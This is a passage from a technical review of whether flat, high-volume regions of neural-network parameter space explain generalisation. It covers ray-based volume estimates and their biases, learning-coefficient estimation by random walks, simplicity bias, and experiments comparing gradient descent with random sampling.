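The missing curved parts are not the main problem. Rays also underestimate the volume of a plain ellipsoid, which they can reach in full.

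Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 0.01 along the other half. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of the radii, which is √(1 × 0.01) = 0.1, so the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.1.

A ray in direction u, where u has length 1, reaches the surface at a distance r given by

1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + u₂²/R₂² + … + u_d²/R_d²

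where Rᵢ is the radius along axis i. About half of a random direction's squared length lies along the narrow axes. The right-hand side is therefore about ½ × 1 + ½ × 10,000, or 5,000, and r is about 0.014. The ray leaves through a narrow side long before it gets far along the wide axes. Since 0.1 is about 7.07 times 0.014, a typical ray gives a volume that is too small by a factor of 7.07^1000, or about 10^850.

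The formula is still exact because its average includes the few directions with very long rays. In this ellipsoid, most of the average of r^d comes from rays about 0.7 long, which lie almost entirely along the wide axes. About one random direction in 10^850 has such a ray. The longest of 3,000 random rays would be only about 0.0154 long, so the estimate would be more than 800 orders of magnitude too low. A thousand times as many rays would raise it by fewer than 20 orders of magnitude.

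The longest ray in a sample usually determines the result. With a million parameters, a ray 0.1% longer than another contributes about 10^434 times as much to the average. Scherlis and Belrose saw this even in a network with 4,810 parameters, where the estimate from 3,000 rays almost equalled the largest single contribution.

The average radius can settle while the volume estimate is still far off. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) used the ray method on models of physical systems and found that the average radius settled after about 3,000 directions. In the ellipsoid above, the average would settle near 0.014 after a few dozen rays, but the volume estimate would still be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

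### Can rays still rank two regions?

Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the probability that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^-m. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat it as a lower bound, which is very safe when the volumes span thousands of orders of magnitude.

But ranking two regions by their lower bounds can give the wrong order. The ellipsoid's volume is 5^1000, or about 10^699, times that of a ball of radius 0.02. A typical ray is 0.014 long in the ellipsoid and 0.02 long in the ball, so the ray method makes the ball look larger by a factor of about 10^150. This happens because the method greatly underestimates the volume of a region with very unequal widths.

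Fan and colleagues defend the method for comparing networks with the same architecture. The differences they measured were often much larger than the numerical errors, and the trends looked the same with 50 directions as with 500. This agreement shows that random scatter is not a serious problem, but it doesn't rule out a bias from the shapes of the regions, which would be almost the same for any practical number of directions.

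### Sampling the flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduced the bias by choosing flat directions more often and correcting for having done so. They draw a random direction u and multiply it by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, which stretches some axes and shrinks others without changing volumes overall. They then measure the distance r along the new direction v = Pu and compute

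V ≈ ω_d × (average of (r/|v|)^d)

where |v| is the length of v. For the ellipsoid, the ideal P multiplies the wide axes by 10 and the narrow axes by 0.1. A typical direction then lies almost entirely along the wide axes, so r is about 0.71. The length of v is about 7.1, which makes r/|v| equal to 0.1, the right answer. With this P, every ray gives the exact volume.

Nobody knows the ideal preconditioner for a real network, so Scherlis and Belrose estimated it from the curvature. For large networks they used the running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, already stores. A parameter with a small average probably has little effect on the loss, so the method moves further in that parameter's direction.

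This raised the estimates for Pythia 31M far above most of those from ordinary rays, so drawing more ordinary rays would probably not have achieved the same. In the network with 4,810 parameters, a separate curvature estimate for each parameter also helped a lot, but the full matrix of curvatures surprisingly hardly helped. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the flattest directions at the centre of the region may not quite line up with its longest directions.

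Since large overestimates are so unlikely, the preconditioner could be tuned by choosing whichever version gave the largest volume. This is safe for one network, but a preconditioner may suit one network better than another and distort a comparison, so the paper also reports results without preconditioning.

### Regions with infinite volume

A more basic problem is that the ordinary volume around a minimum can be infinite, however the rays are chosen. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that in a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, every minimum belongs to a connected low-loss region of infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero.

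The proof starts with a small cube of low-loss networks around the minimum. Multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the second layer's by α turns the cube into another set of low-loss networks. If the layers have equal numbers of weights, the two sets have the same volume. With a large enough α they don't overlap, and repeating the step gives infinitely many separate copies of equal volume. If the layers have different numbers of weights, a suitable α makes a single copy as large as we like. The full volume of the region is therefore infinite for good and bad minima alike, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

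Their objection to sharpness uses the same rescaling, which can make the steepest curvature as large as we like. Huang and colleagues knew of this objection and adjusted for the size of the weights when they measured sharpness. Fan and colleagues make a similar adjustment for rays by making each random step proportional to the size of the weights it changes. At (10, 0.1), for example, the steps in a are ten times as large as at (1, 1), and the steps in b are a tenth as large. The loss then changes exactly the same way along matching rays from the two points. But distances now have different units at different points, so the result is no longer an ordinary volume. Huang and colleagues left open how to define volume in a space where rescaling doesn't matter.

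Scherlis and Belrose instead measure a region's probability under the initialisation distribution. This makes every volume finite, but equivalent networks can have different local volumes. If a and b are each drawn from a standard Gaussian, the part of the strip visible from (1, 1) has a probability of about 1%, while the part visible from (10, 0.1) has a probability below 1 in ten million, because a random draw of a is almost never that large.

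The success of guess and check depends on the probability of the whole function, which is about 2.7% here, counting both branches of the curve. This total is the same whichever of the equivalent networks training found, but the local volume is not. Two trained networks may therefore have different local volumes just because one has large weights in one layer and small weights in the next.

Dinh and colleagues also object that we can describe the same networks with different parameters. Suppose we replace each weight w by a parameter v with w = v³. The intervals from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1.1 are equally wide in w, but in v the first is about 14 times as wide as the second. With 1,000 weights, the ratio of the volumes is about 10^1143.

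For guess and check, measuring volume with the initialisation distribution removes the dependence on the choice of parameters. If we rewrite the weights w as new parameters v and convert the distribution to match, every set of networks keeps the same probability. But gradient descent takes different steps when we train v instead of w, so a volume can help to predict the outcome of training only if we measure it in the parameters that training adjusts.

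### Defining the region by behaviour

The low-loss region around a trained network can include networks that behave quite differently from it. Scherlis and Belrose therefore mostly use a stricter condition, which requires a network's predictions to stay close to the trained network's. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and usually require an average below 0.01 nats, its unit. For example, if the trained network gives each of two words a 50% chance, a network that gives them 57% and 43% differs from it by about 0.01 nats.

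The divergence is zero at the trained network and never negative, so the method works even on a network halfway through training, where the loss could still fall in many directions. It also needs only inputs, without labels. The drawback is that it relates less directly to the volume hypothesis, which concerns all networks with low training loss. Scherlis and Belrose expect low-divergence and low-loss regions to behave similarly because the curvatures of the divergence and the loss are closely related.

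The choice of inputs also affects the measured volume. The measurement for Pythia 31M used 20 texts with 10,926 tokens in total. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so at least three-quarters of them don't appear in these texts. The input weights for the missing tokens can therefore vary without changing the model's outputs on these texts, like the weights attached to blank pixels.

### What the Pythia figure means

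The estimated probability for Pythia 31M is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Spread evenly over the model's roughly 31 million parameters, that is a factor of about 10^11.6 per parameter, as if each one had to take the right value to within one part in 400 billion.

Scherlis and Belrose interpret the negative logarithm of the local volume as the amount of information in the network. For Pythia, this is about 39 bits per parameter, but 32 bits per parameter are enough to store the whole network at the precision computers normally use. The estimate must therefore include something besides the precision that Pythia's behaviour requires.

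The Gaussian measure may account for much of the excess. Suppose a network had no constraints at all, so that its region was the whole of parameter space and the true probability was 1. A typical ray from the network is nearly perpendicular to the line between the network and the origin. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance of a point on the ray from the origin is then about |θ|² + r², where |θ| is the network's own distance from the origin. The Gaussian density is lower all along the ray by the same factor, and instead of 1 the method typically gives

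e^(−|θ|²/(2σ²))

where σ is the standard deviation of the initialisation. If the trained weights have a typical size of z times σ, this is a factor of about 10^(0.22z²) per parameter. It is 10^2 if z is 3, and it would explain the whole Pythia figure if z were about 7.3. Part of this reduction is real, because a random draw rarely produces large values for the weights that need them. For weights that don't affect behaviour, it is an error of the method.

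Changing the threshold gives further evidence that the estimate is too low. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume was roughly proportional to the threshold raised to the power d/2. For Pythia, tightening the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats would lower the estimate to about 1 in 10^390,000,000. If the same relationship holds for looser thresholds, a threshold of 10 nats would raise it to about 1 in 10^310,000,000.

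But 10 nats is a loose requirement. A model that assigns equal probability to all 50,000 tokens differs from any other model by at most 10.8 nats, and by less if the other model is uncertain. A newly initialised language model makes nearly uniform predictions, so many random draws would probably meet the requirement. Some of them may lie outside the star domain, because the divergence could rise above 10 nats on the straight line from the trained model. Even so, a probability of 1 in 10^310,000,000 is hard to believe, and most of the original figure probably comes from the method and the choice of measure.

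Scherlis and Belrose also tracked Pythia's local volume during training. It dropped quickly at first, then fell smoothly at a roughly exponential rate. They had predicted a fall because a network that has learned more should take more information to describe. Growing weights would also lower the estimate through the Gaussian factor, so the fall doesn't measure learning alone. They also applied the method to deliberately spoiled networks to test whether networks that generalise worse have smaller volumes.

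### Estimating the learning coefficient with a random walk

Another approach is to let a random walk explore the region, instead of measuring its width along straight lines. *The Local Learning Coefficient* introduced a method of this kind that works on large networks. The walk starts at the trained network. Each step moves a little downhill, adds random noise, and pulls the network slightly back towards its starting point. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate of the learning coefficient is

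λ ≈ Nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where N is the number of training examples and β, which is 1/ln N, controls how far the noise can push the network uphill.

A quadratic loss shows why this works. Along an axis with curvature h, the walk spreads out until its squared distance from the centre averages 1/(Nβh), if we ignore the weak pull back to the start. Each curved axis raises the loss by h/2 times that squared distance, which averages 1/(2Nβ) whatever the value of h. Flat axes add nothing, so with 100 curved axes the loss rises by 50/(Nβ) on average. Multiplying by Nβ gives 50, half the number of curved axes.

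The walk avoids the main weakness of rays because it moves far along wide axes and only a little along narrow ones. But the curvature cancels, so the result doesn't depend on the widths. If one region is ten times as wide as another along each of a million curved axes, its volume is 10^1,000,000 times as large, but the two have the same learning coefficient. The advantage is that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters, including the rescaling of layers.

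Scherlis and Belrose found that volume grows with the threshold to the power d/2, which seems to conflict with this approach. That exponent would mean a learning coefficient of about 15 million for Pythia, as if every direction were constrained, but researchers using SGLD estimate coefficients lower than d/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using the KL divergence instead of the loss, or from the Gaussian measure.

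The ray method could also produce this exponent when the true one is much smaller. If the loss is quadratic, the length r of any ray with a component along a curved axis is proportional to the square root of the threshold. Almost every random ray has such a component, so r^d is proportional to the threshold to the power d/2 even if most axes are flat. With a million axes of which only 100 are curved, the true exponent is 50, but the method would give 500,000 unless the rays were long enough for the Gaussian to cut them off.

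### How accurate are the random walks?

Exact learning coefficients are available for very few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the coefficient if the function is a polynomial in two variables, but neural networks can have millions of parameters. The main large-scale test of estimated coefficients uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. These networks compute only linear functions, but their solution surfaces are complicated, and mathematicians have derived their exact coefficients. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, the estimates agreed well with theory for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true value is unknown for an ordinary image network, so there the paper relies only on comparisons between similar networks.

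Those tests compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient found anywhere on the solution surface, which can be lower than the coefficient at the point tested. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a stricter test by generating solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate, and used it to compare five kinds of random walk. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions, and many of its runs diverged where its average error was close to zero. Two versions that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of settings, but overestimated the coefficient at less degenerate solutions. For those less degenerate solutions, calculating the true coefficient was practical only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters.

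No theorem guarantees that these walks give the right answer in a neural network. The usual proofs require a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that linear networks with more than one layer break this condition. Wrong answers can also be hard to spot. On a small language model, one of the adaptive versions failed obviously when the steps were too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate number.

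Compression provides an independent check, because a wide solution region should tolerate more rounding of the weights. Networks with lower learning coefficients should therefore be easier to compress. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They limited every weight to a fixed set of values and found the smallest set that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over much of training, the size of this set rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

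This is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of the networks. It doesn't show that their absolute values are right, since estimates all ten times too large would fit a straight line equally well. Urdshals and colleagues think the estimates probably differ from the true values, and they found that the estimates depend on the settings of the walk.

Random walks could also measure volume. Scherlis and Belrose propose running a series, from one that ignores the loss to one that stays close to the minimum. The average loss at each stage shows how quickly the accessible volume is shrinking, and adding up these changes gives the total log-volume. This would be much slower than using rays, but it could show how far off the ray estimates are. Pakman and colleagues use a related sampling method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, to estimate volumes across the whole parameter space of small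 networks instead of around one trained network.

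## Do simpler and better-generalising solutions occupy more volume?

In most standard networks, simple functions fill far more of parameter space than complicated ones. If the rule behind the data is simple enough for the number of training examples, networks that generalise well fill more of the low-loss space than networks that generalise badly. With very few examples, the largest regions researchers have measured belong to networks that fit those examples but do badly on new ones.

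### From parameters to functions

Volume is a property of sets of parameters, while simplicity is a property of functions, so we need a way to link the two. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map, which maps each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes with it. A function's volume is the volume of the set of parameters that map to it. If we measure volume with the initialisation distribution, this is the probability that a randomly initialised network computes the function.

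Many settings of the weights give the same function. In the network with output abx, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) do. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, also leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 40 different units has 40! (about 8 × 10^47) equivalent orderings. This redundancy favours some functions because they have more of it than others. If 5 of the 40 units are enough to compute a function, the other 35 can be idle, and most of an idle unit's weights can take any value.

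The map from parameters to functions is uneven even for a single unit. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. With four possible inputs, there are 16 possible functions, so each would have a probability of 6.25% if they were equally likely. If w₁, w₂ and b come from a standard Gaussian, the unit outputs 1 on every input 28% of the time and 0 on every input another 28%. It computes "x₁ and x₂" only 1.5% of the time, and it can't compute "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" at all.

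Valle Pérez and colleagues did a larger version of this experiment. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units, and one output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. The network can compute almost all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

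Some functions came up repeatedly. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), or about 1% for the most common one. If this pattern holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can directly show only about ten orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their lists of outputs.

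### Why likely functions have short descriptions

A general bound predicts this pattern:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f's outputs. No algorithm can compute the exact value for every function, so researchers use the compressed length instead.

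The bound holds because a likely function has a short description. If f has probability p, at most 1/p functions are at least as likely, because the probabilities add up to 1. We can therefore identify f by describing the architecture and the initialisation, then giving f's place in a list of functions ranked by probability. The place takes about log₂(1/p) bits, and the rest takes a fixed number of bits. K(f) is then at most log₂(1/p) plus a constant, so p is at most a constant times 2^(−K(f)).

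This argument works for any map with a short description, whether or not it involves a neural network. But it gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a particular simple function could still be rare. It also doesn't prove that a map is biased towards any functions. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^(−128), and the bound would still hold because none of them needs much more than 128 bits to describe. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, the bound describes the form a bias would take if there were one. The evidence that neural networks have this bias comes from experiments.

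### Which networks have the bias

The strength of the bias depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small networks and measured how quickly each network's output varied across a grid of inputs. Nearly all the networks with rectified linear units computed smooth, slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With other activation functions, such as tanh and sine, the networks computed much more complex functions when they had larger weights or more layers.

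Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the functions simple at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Both are standard in transformers, the architecture behind language models. Transformers with random weights also produced simple sequences. Teney and colleagues also built a network without the bias towards simplicity by making the strength of each frequency a separate parameter. Its random functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless after training.

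Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used tanh networks to test whether a weaker bias towards simple functions leads to worse generalisation. They kept the seven-input task and weakened the bias by making the spread of the initial weights up to eight times as large. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the networks with the largest initial weights made far more errors. When the target was very complex, all the networks did badly.

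The networks with large initial weights were still strongly biased towards simple functions by most standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions that are 100 bits more complex are collectively 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. With a slightly weaker bias, complex functions therefore occupy almost all the volume.

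Image networks likewise generalised worse as their initial weights grew. Larger initial weights also change how training proceeds, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of volume. On the seven-input task, however, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions fairly well using only the random draws and the errors that functions of each complexity make.

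Researchers at EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose work, reasoned that if complex functions have less volume, random networks with more layers or larger weights should have smaller local volumes. They found no such trend. In networks trained on modular addition, local volume was also a poor predictor of which architectures learned to generalise. But local volume covers only the region around one network, and a function may occupy many separate regions. These results are stronger evidence against local volume as a measure of complexity than against a bias towards simple functions.

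### When the bias is too strong

Volume can favour functions that are too simple to be useful. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) calculated where networks end up if training adds constant random noise and weakly pulls every weight towards zero. They then let the pull shrink to nothing, so the weights could spread over an ever larger space.

In the network with output abx, this process favours no value of the product ab over another, apart from the effect of the loss. In linear networks with larger weight matrices, it favours functions of low rank, which depend on fewer independent combinations of the inputs. In networks of rectified linear units, it favours inactive units. In the extreme case, which Portilheiro and colleagues call "heat death", nearly all the probability falls on networks that output zero, even if that fits the data poorly.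 This happens because an inactive unit's weights can vary freely, so the volume of networks with inactive units grows faster than the rest as the space expands.

Ordinary training doesn't run for an unlimited time with constant noise, so this argument identifies a potential problem with volume but doesn't predict how real networks will behave. A milder version of the problem does occur in practice. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes experiments in which transformers were so strongly biased towards simple functions that researchers could construct noisy datasets the transformers failed to learn from.

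### Why a likely target needs fewer examples

If random networks often compute the target function, guess and check needs few examples to generalise. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target exactly. A network that does so fits any correctly labelled training set, so guess and check stops within about 1/p draws on average. These draws are effectively a list of about 1/p candidates chosen without looking at the data, and the training examples only have to rule out the candidates that generalise poorly.

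Suppose we call a network bad if it is wrong on at least a fraction ε of new inputs. It fits N random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below e^(−εN). Among 1/p candidates, the expected number of bad ones that fit is therefore below

e^(−εN)/p

This is tiny once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turn the argument into a precise guarantee. The chosen network has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if N is larger than

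[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε

For an error below 5% with 95% confidence, this comes to about 4,800 examples if p is 1 in 10^100, and about 9,400 if p is 1 in 10^200. Both are modest numbers of examples, so volume can explain why a random solution would generalise even when p is far too small for anyone to find one by guessing.

Here, a network generalises well when the target matches the functions that its architecture favours. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a rival explanation. The functions with the most volume are the same for every task, but how well they generalise depends on the task. If the target is a random list of outputs, p is tiny, and the guarantee requires more examples than there are possible inputs.

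### Narrow teachers

To use the guarantee, we need a lower limit on p. Buzaglo and colleagues derive one by assuming that a narrow network, the teacher, labels the data without error. The student network, which learns from these labels, has the same number of layers but more units in each. Every weight takes one of Q values, including zero, chosen at random with equal probability. The task has two classes, and a unit with a total input of zero must output zero.

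The proof counts the weights that must have specific values for the student to copy the teacher. Suppose both networks have 100 inputs, one hidden layer and one output, with 10 hidden units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. The student copies the teacher if 10 of its hidden units have the same weights as the teacher's and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 10 × 100 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights, or 2,000 of the student's 101,000 weights. The remaining 99,000 can take any value because they feed only into units that don't affect the output. The probability p is therefore at least Q^(−2,000).

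With 16 possible values per weight, about 56,000 examples would guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. If all 101,000 weights had to be right, the same formula would require 2.8 million. In deeper networks, the student's width matters more, unless each unit has a scaling factor that can be set to zero to switch the unit off. With these scaling factors, the number of examples depends mainly on the size of the teacher.

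The theorem also limits the share of interpolating networks with high error. In this case, with 100,000 training examples, fewer than 1 in 10^322 of the interpolating networks would have an error above 10%, for all but a similarly tiny fraction of training sets. With 50,000 examples, the theorem gives no guarantee.

The argument's weak point is that nobody knows whether real tasks have a narrow teacher. ResNet50, a standard image network, has an error of about 25% on a large set of photographs. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that for their bound to match this, the teacher could have only about 159,000 parameters, with each layer one-twentieth as wide as ResNet50's. They can't confirm that such a network exists. They also prove a version of the bound for networks with one hidden layer and continuous weights. It requires the training examples to lie some distance from the teacher's decision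 boundaries, instead of requiring a fixed set of weight values. For generic data such as Gaussian noise, this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the original.

### Networks trained to fail on new data

Several groups have compared the volumes of the regions around ordinary networks and around networks deliberately made to fail on new data. Huang and colleagues compared two networks trained on images of house numbers and estimated that the region around the one that generalised well was larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a 9% difference in average radius is enough to produce this gap.

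Huang and colleagues explain the difference by how close the networks' decision boundaries come to the training examples. On a toy task with two interlocking spirals, the good network's boundary stayed far from the points, so small changes to the weights moved it without misclassifying any of them. The bad network's boundary wound closely around individual points, leaving many of them in small or narrow regions of their own class, where a slight change to the weights was enough to misclassify them.

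Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison on small colour photographs, using a modern image network with 3.4 million parameters and their improved estimator. The spoiled network again ended with the smaller local volume, with or without preconditioning, even when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two networks perform alike. For much of training, however, the spoiled network had the larger volume. Its volume became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on held-out images began to worsen.

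These results fit the volume hypothesis, but they also have a simpler explanation. A spoiled network must also give wrong answers on a second set of images. This adds constraints, and extra constraints reduce volume whether they help or harm generalisation. A fairer test would add constraints that improve generalisation.

### Large regions that generalise badly

When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to the training set, the resulting networks had smaller volumes on the original data, as in the earlier experiments. Adding as little as 3% made a noticeable difference, with a few exceptions on colour photographs. When they added correctly labelled images instead, the networks generalised much better, but their volumes on the original data were also smaller.

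The table compares networks trained on a full dataset with networks trained on 0.1% of it (50 or 60 images). When volume was measured on the small dataset, the networks trained only on that dataset had larger volumes.

| Task and network | Test accuracy, all data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 99.1% | 70.5% |
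| Colour photographs, fully connected | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| Colour photographs, convolutional | 75.5% | 23.0% |

Solutions that generalise better therefore exist for the small dataset, but they occupy small regions. For the fully connected networks, random rays from the small-data networks extended further than any ray from the full-data ones. Volume estimates from rays can be wrong when regions have very different shapes, but the error would have to be large and consistent to produce this result.

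The mislabelled images shrank the volumes more than the same number of correctly labelled ones did. Fan and colleagues infer that a small dataset has many small regions that generalise badly and a few that generalise well. Searching for small regions would therefore be a poor way to find good networks. When the researchers kept the dataset fixed and varied the training method, networks in larger regions usually had better test accuracy.

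### How more data reverses the ranking

As the dataset grows, crude solutions stop fitting it. Suppose that networks computing the correct rule have a total probability of 10^(−1000) under the initialisation distribution. Crude networks that are wrong on 30% of new inputs have a total probability of 10^(−300). Each random training example leaves all of the correct networks and, on average, 70% of the remaining crude ones. After N examples, the crude networks still in the running have an average probability of

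10^(−300) × 0.7^N

This equals 10^(−1000) when N is about 4,520. With 60 examples, the crude networks occupy about 10^691 times as much volume as the correct ones, but with 5,000 examples, the correct ones occupy about 10^74 times as much as the crude ones. The correct networks' volume stays the same, so the reversal happens only because the extra examples rule out crude networks.

Fan and colleagues saw much the same process when measuring a set of trained networks on growing datasets. Once the data included images a network had not trained on, its region shrank rapidly and often disappeared because the network's own loss rose above the threshold. Networks trained on more data then had the largest regions, but even these shrank, since adding data adds constraints that every solution has to satisfy. For one digit network with about 235,000 parameters, ten times as much data shortened the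 longest ray by about a third, which lowers the estimated volume by some 43,000 orders of magnitude.

The ranking was less clear for the spirals and modular arithmetic, where some networks trained on larger datasets had bigger regions than the networks trained on the dataset in question. The differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that the solutions training found on these tasks might be individually small but numerous.

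Modular arithmetic also provides a case where a region shrinks as the solution improves. Networks on this task can "grok", meaning that they fit the training data early but generalise only much later. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, the test accuracy rose sharply, and the volume fell steadily. Other researchers have found that the final networks use a compact algorithm. A function can therefore be simple to describe and still occupy a small region around the network that computes it. This is consistent with the bound on P(f), which concerns a function's total volume and allows simple functions to be rare.

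### Weighing fit against volume

The comparison so far assumes that one solution fits perfectly. When every solution has some loss, singular learning theory gives a formula for the trade-off. Suppose a network assigns probabilities to the possible labels, and L is the average of −ln(probability of the right label) over the N training examples. If we sampled a label for each example from these probabilities, all N labels would be right with probability e^(−NL). We can therefore run a softer version of guess and check, which keeps each randomly drawn network with probability e^(−NL).

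To compare two regions, we add up these probabilities over each. Let L₀ be the lowest loss in a region, and let the volume with excess loss below c be proportional to c^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. The volume with excess loss between c and c + dc is then proportional to λc^(λ−1) dc, so the region's total weight is proportional to

e^(−NL₀) × ∫ λc^(λ−1) e^(−Nc) dc

The factor e^(−Nc) removes most networks whose excess loss is much above 1/N. The volume that remains is proportional to (1/N)^λ, and the integral confirms this when N is large. Taking the negative logarithm of the total weight gives

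NL₀ + λ ln N

plus a part that hardly changes with N. The region with the lower value is favoured. The first term measures how badly the region's best network fits the data, and the second measures how small the region is. Because N grows much faster than ln N, accuracy eventually matters more than volume.

Suppose one solution classifies photographs of animals by background colour. It has a loss of 0.3 and 40 constrained directions, so λ is 20. Another uses the animals' shapes, with a loss of 0.2 and 240 constrained directions, so λ is 120. If we ignore the constants, the formula gives these values:

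| Examples | Colour: 0.3N + 20 ln N | Shape: 0.2N + 120 ln N | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 438 | 1,029 | Colour, by a factor of about 10^257 |
| 10,000 | 3,184 | 3,105 | Shape, by a factor of about 10^34 |
| 100,000 | 30,230 | 21,382 | Shape, by a factor of about 10^3843 |

The formula starts to favour the shape solution at about 9,100 examples. With fewer examples, it favours the colour solution, which is less accurate but has fewer constraints. If the two had the same loss, more data would never reverse this ranking. The colour solution's advantage would grow in proportion to N^100, so among equally accurate solutions the formula increasingly favours the one with fewer constraints. These factors apply to random sampling, and gradient descent may find the two solutions in quite different proportions.

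## Does random sampling find the same solutions as gradient descent?

Random sampling and gradient descent produce networks with similar test accuracy in some experiments, but gradient descent does far better in others. With a few dozen training images, random networks that merely classify those images correctly do much worse on new images than trained networks. The gap narrows with more data and mostly disappears in studies that compare networks with similar training losses.

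These experiments test the volume hypothesis, which Chiang, Ni and colleagues named in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). As Scherlis and Belrose quote it, the hypothesis is that training may favour good solutions because of a "volume disparity" between their larger regions and the smaller regions of other solutions. Other researchers use the name for slightly different claims. Fan and colleagues, for example, take it to mean that training tends to find flat minima because they are large, and that flat minima generalise well.

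The hypothesis is that good networks fill most of the volume of networks that fit the training data, and that training picks among these networks roughly in proportion to volume. Guess-and-check picks them exactly in proportion to volume, so its average test accuracy shows how good a typical network that fits the training data is. If trained networks do clearly better, training isn't sampling by volume. If the two methods do equally well, the result is consistent with the hypothesis, but they could still be finding different functions with the same accuracy.

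### Comparing individual functions

A stricter test measures how often each method finds each particular function. Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this test in 2018 on functions of binary inputs and found that two variants of SGD produced individual functions about as often as approximate random sampling did.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran a much larger version with handwritten digits. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and classified digits as odd or even. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, with new initial weights each time, and stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They identified a function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 (about 10^30) different functions.

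Guess and check could never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers used an approximation. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve, called a Gaussian process. A formula gives the new distribution once the outputs on the training images are known, so the researchers could draw functions that fit the data without searching. They call this Bayesian sampling because it starts with the distribution of random networks and updates it on the data.

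The trained networks had an average test error of 1.88%, compared with 1.61% for the random samples. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random samples. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the results of each method, and their frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, and for several variants of SGD.

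This is good evidence that the two methods behave alike on these tasks, but the agreement is less striking than it seems from the figure of 10^30. Only 5,051 functions make at most two mistakes on 100 images. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so a function's frequency was roughly the product of one probability for each image. Two methods will therefore find each function with similar frequency if they have similar error rates and tend to misclassify the same images, and some images, such as a 4 that looks like a 9, may be hard for almost any classifier.

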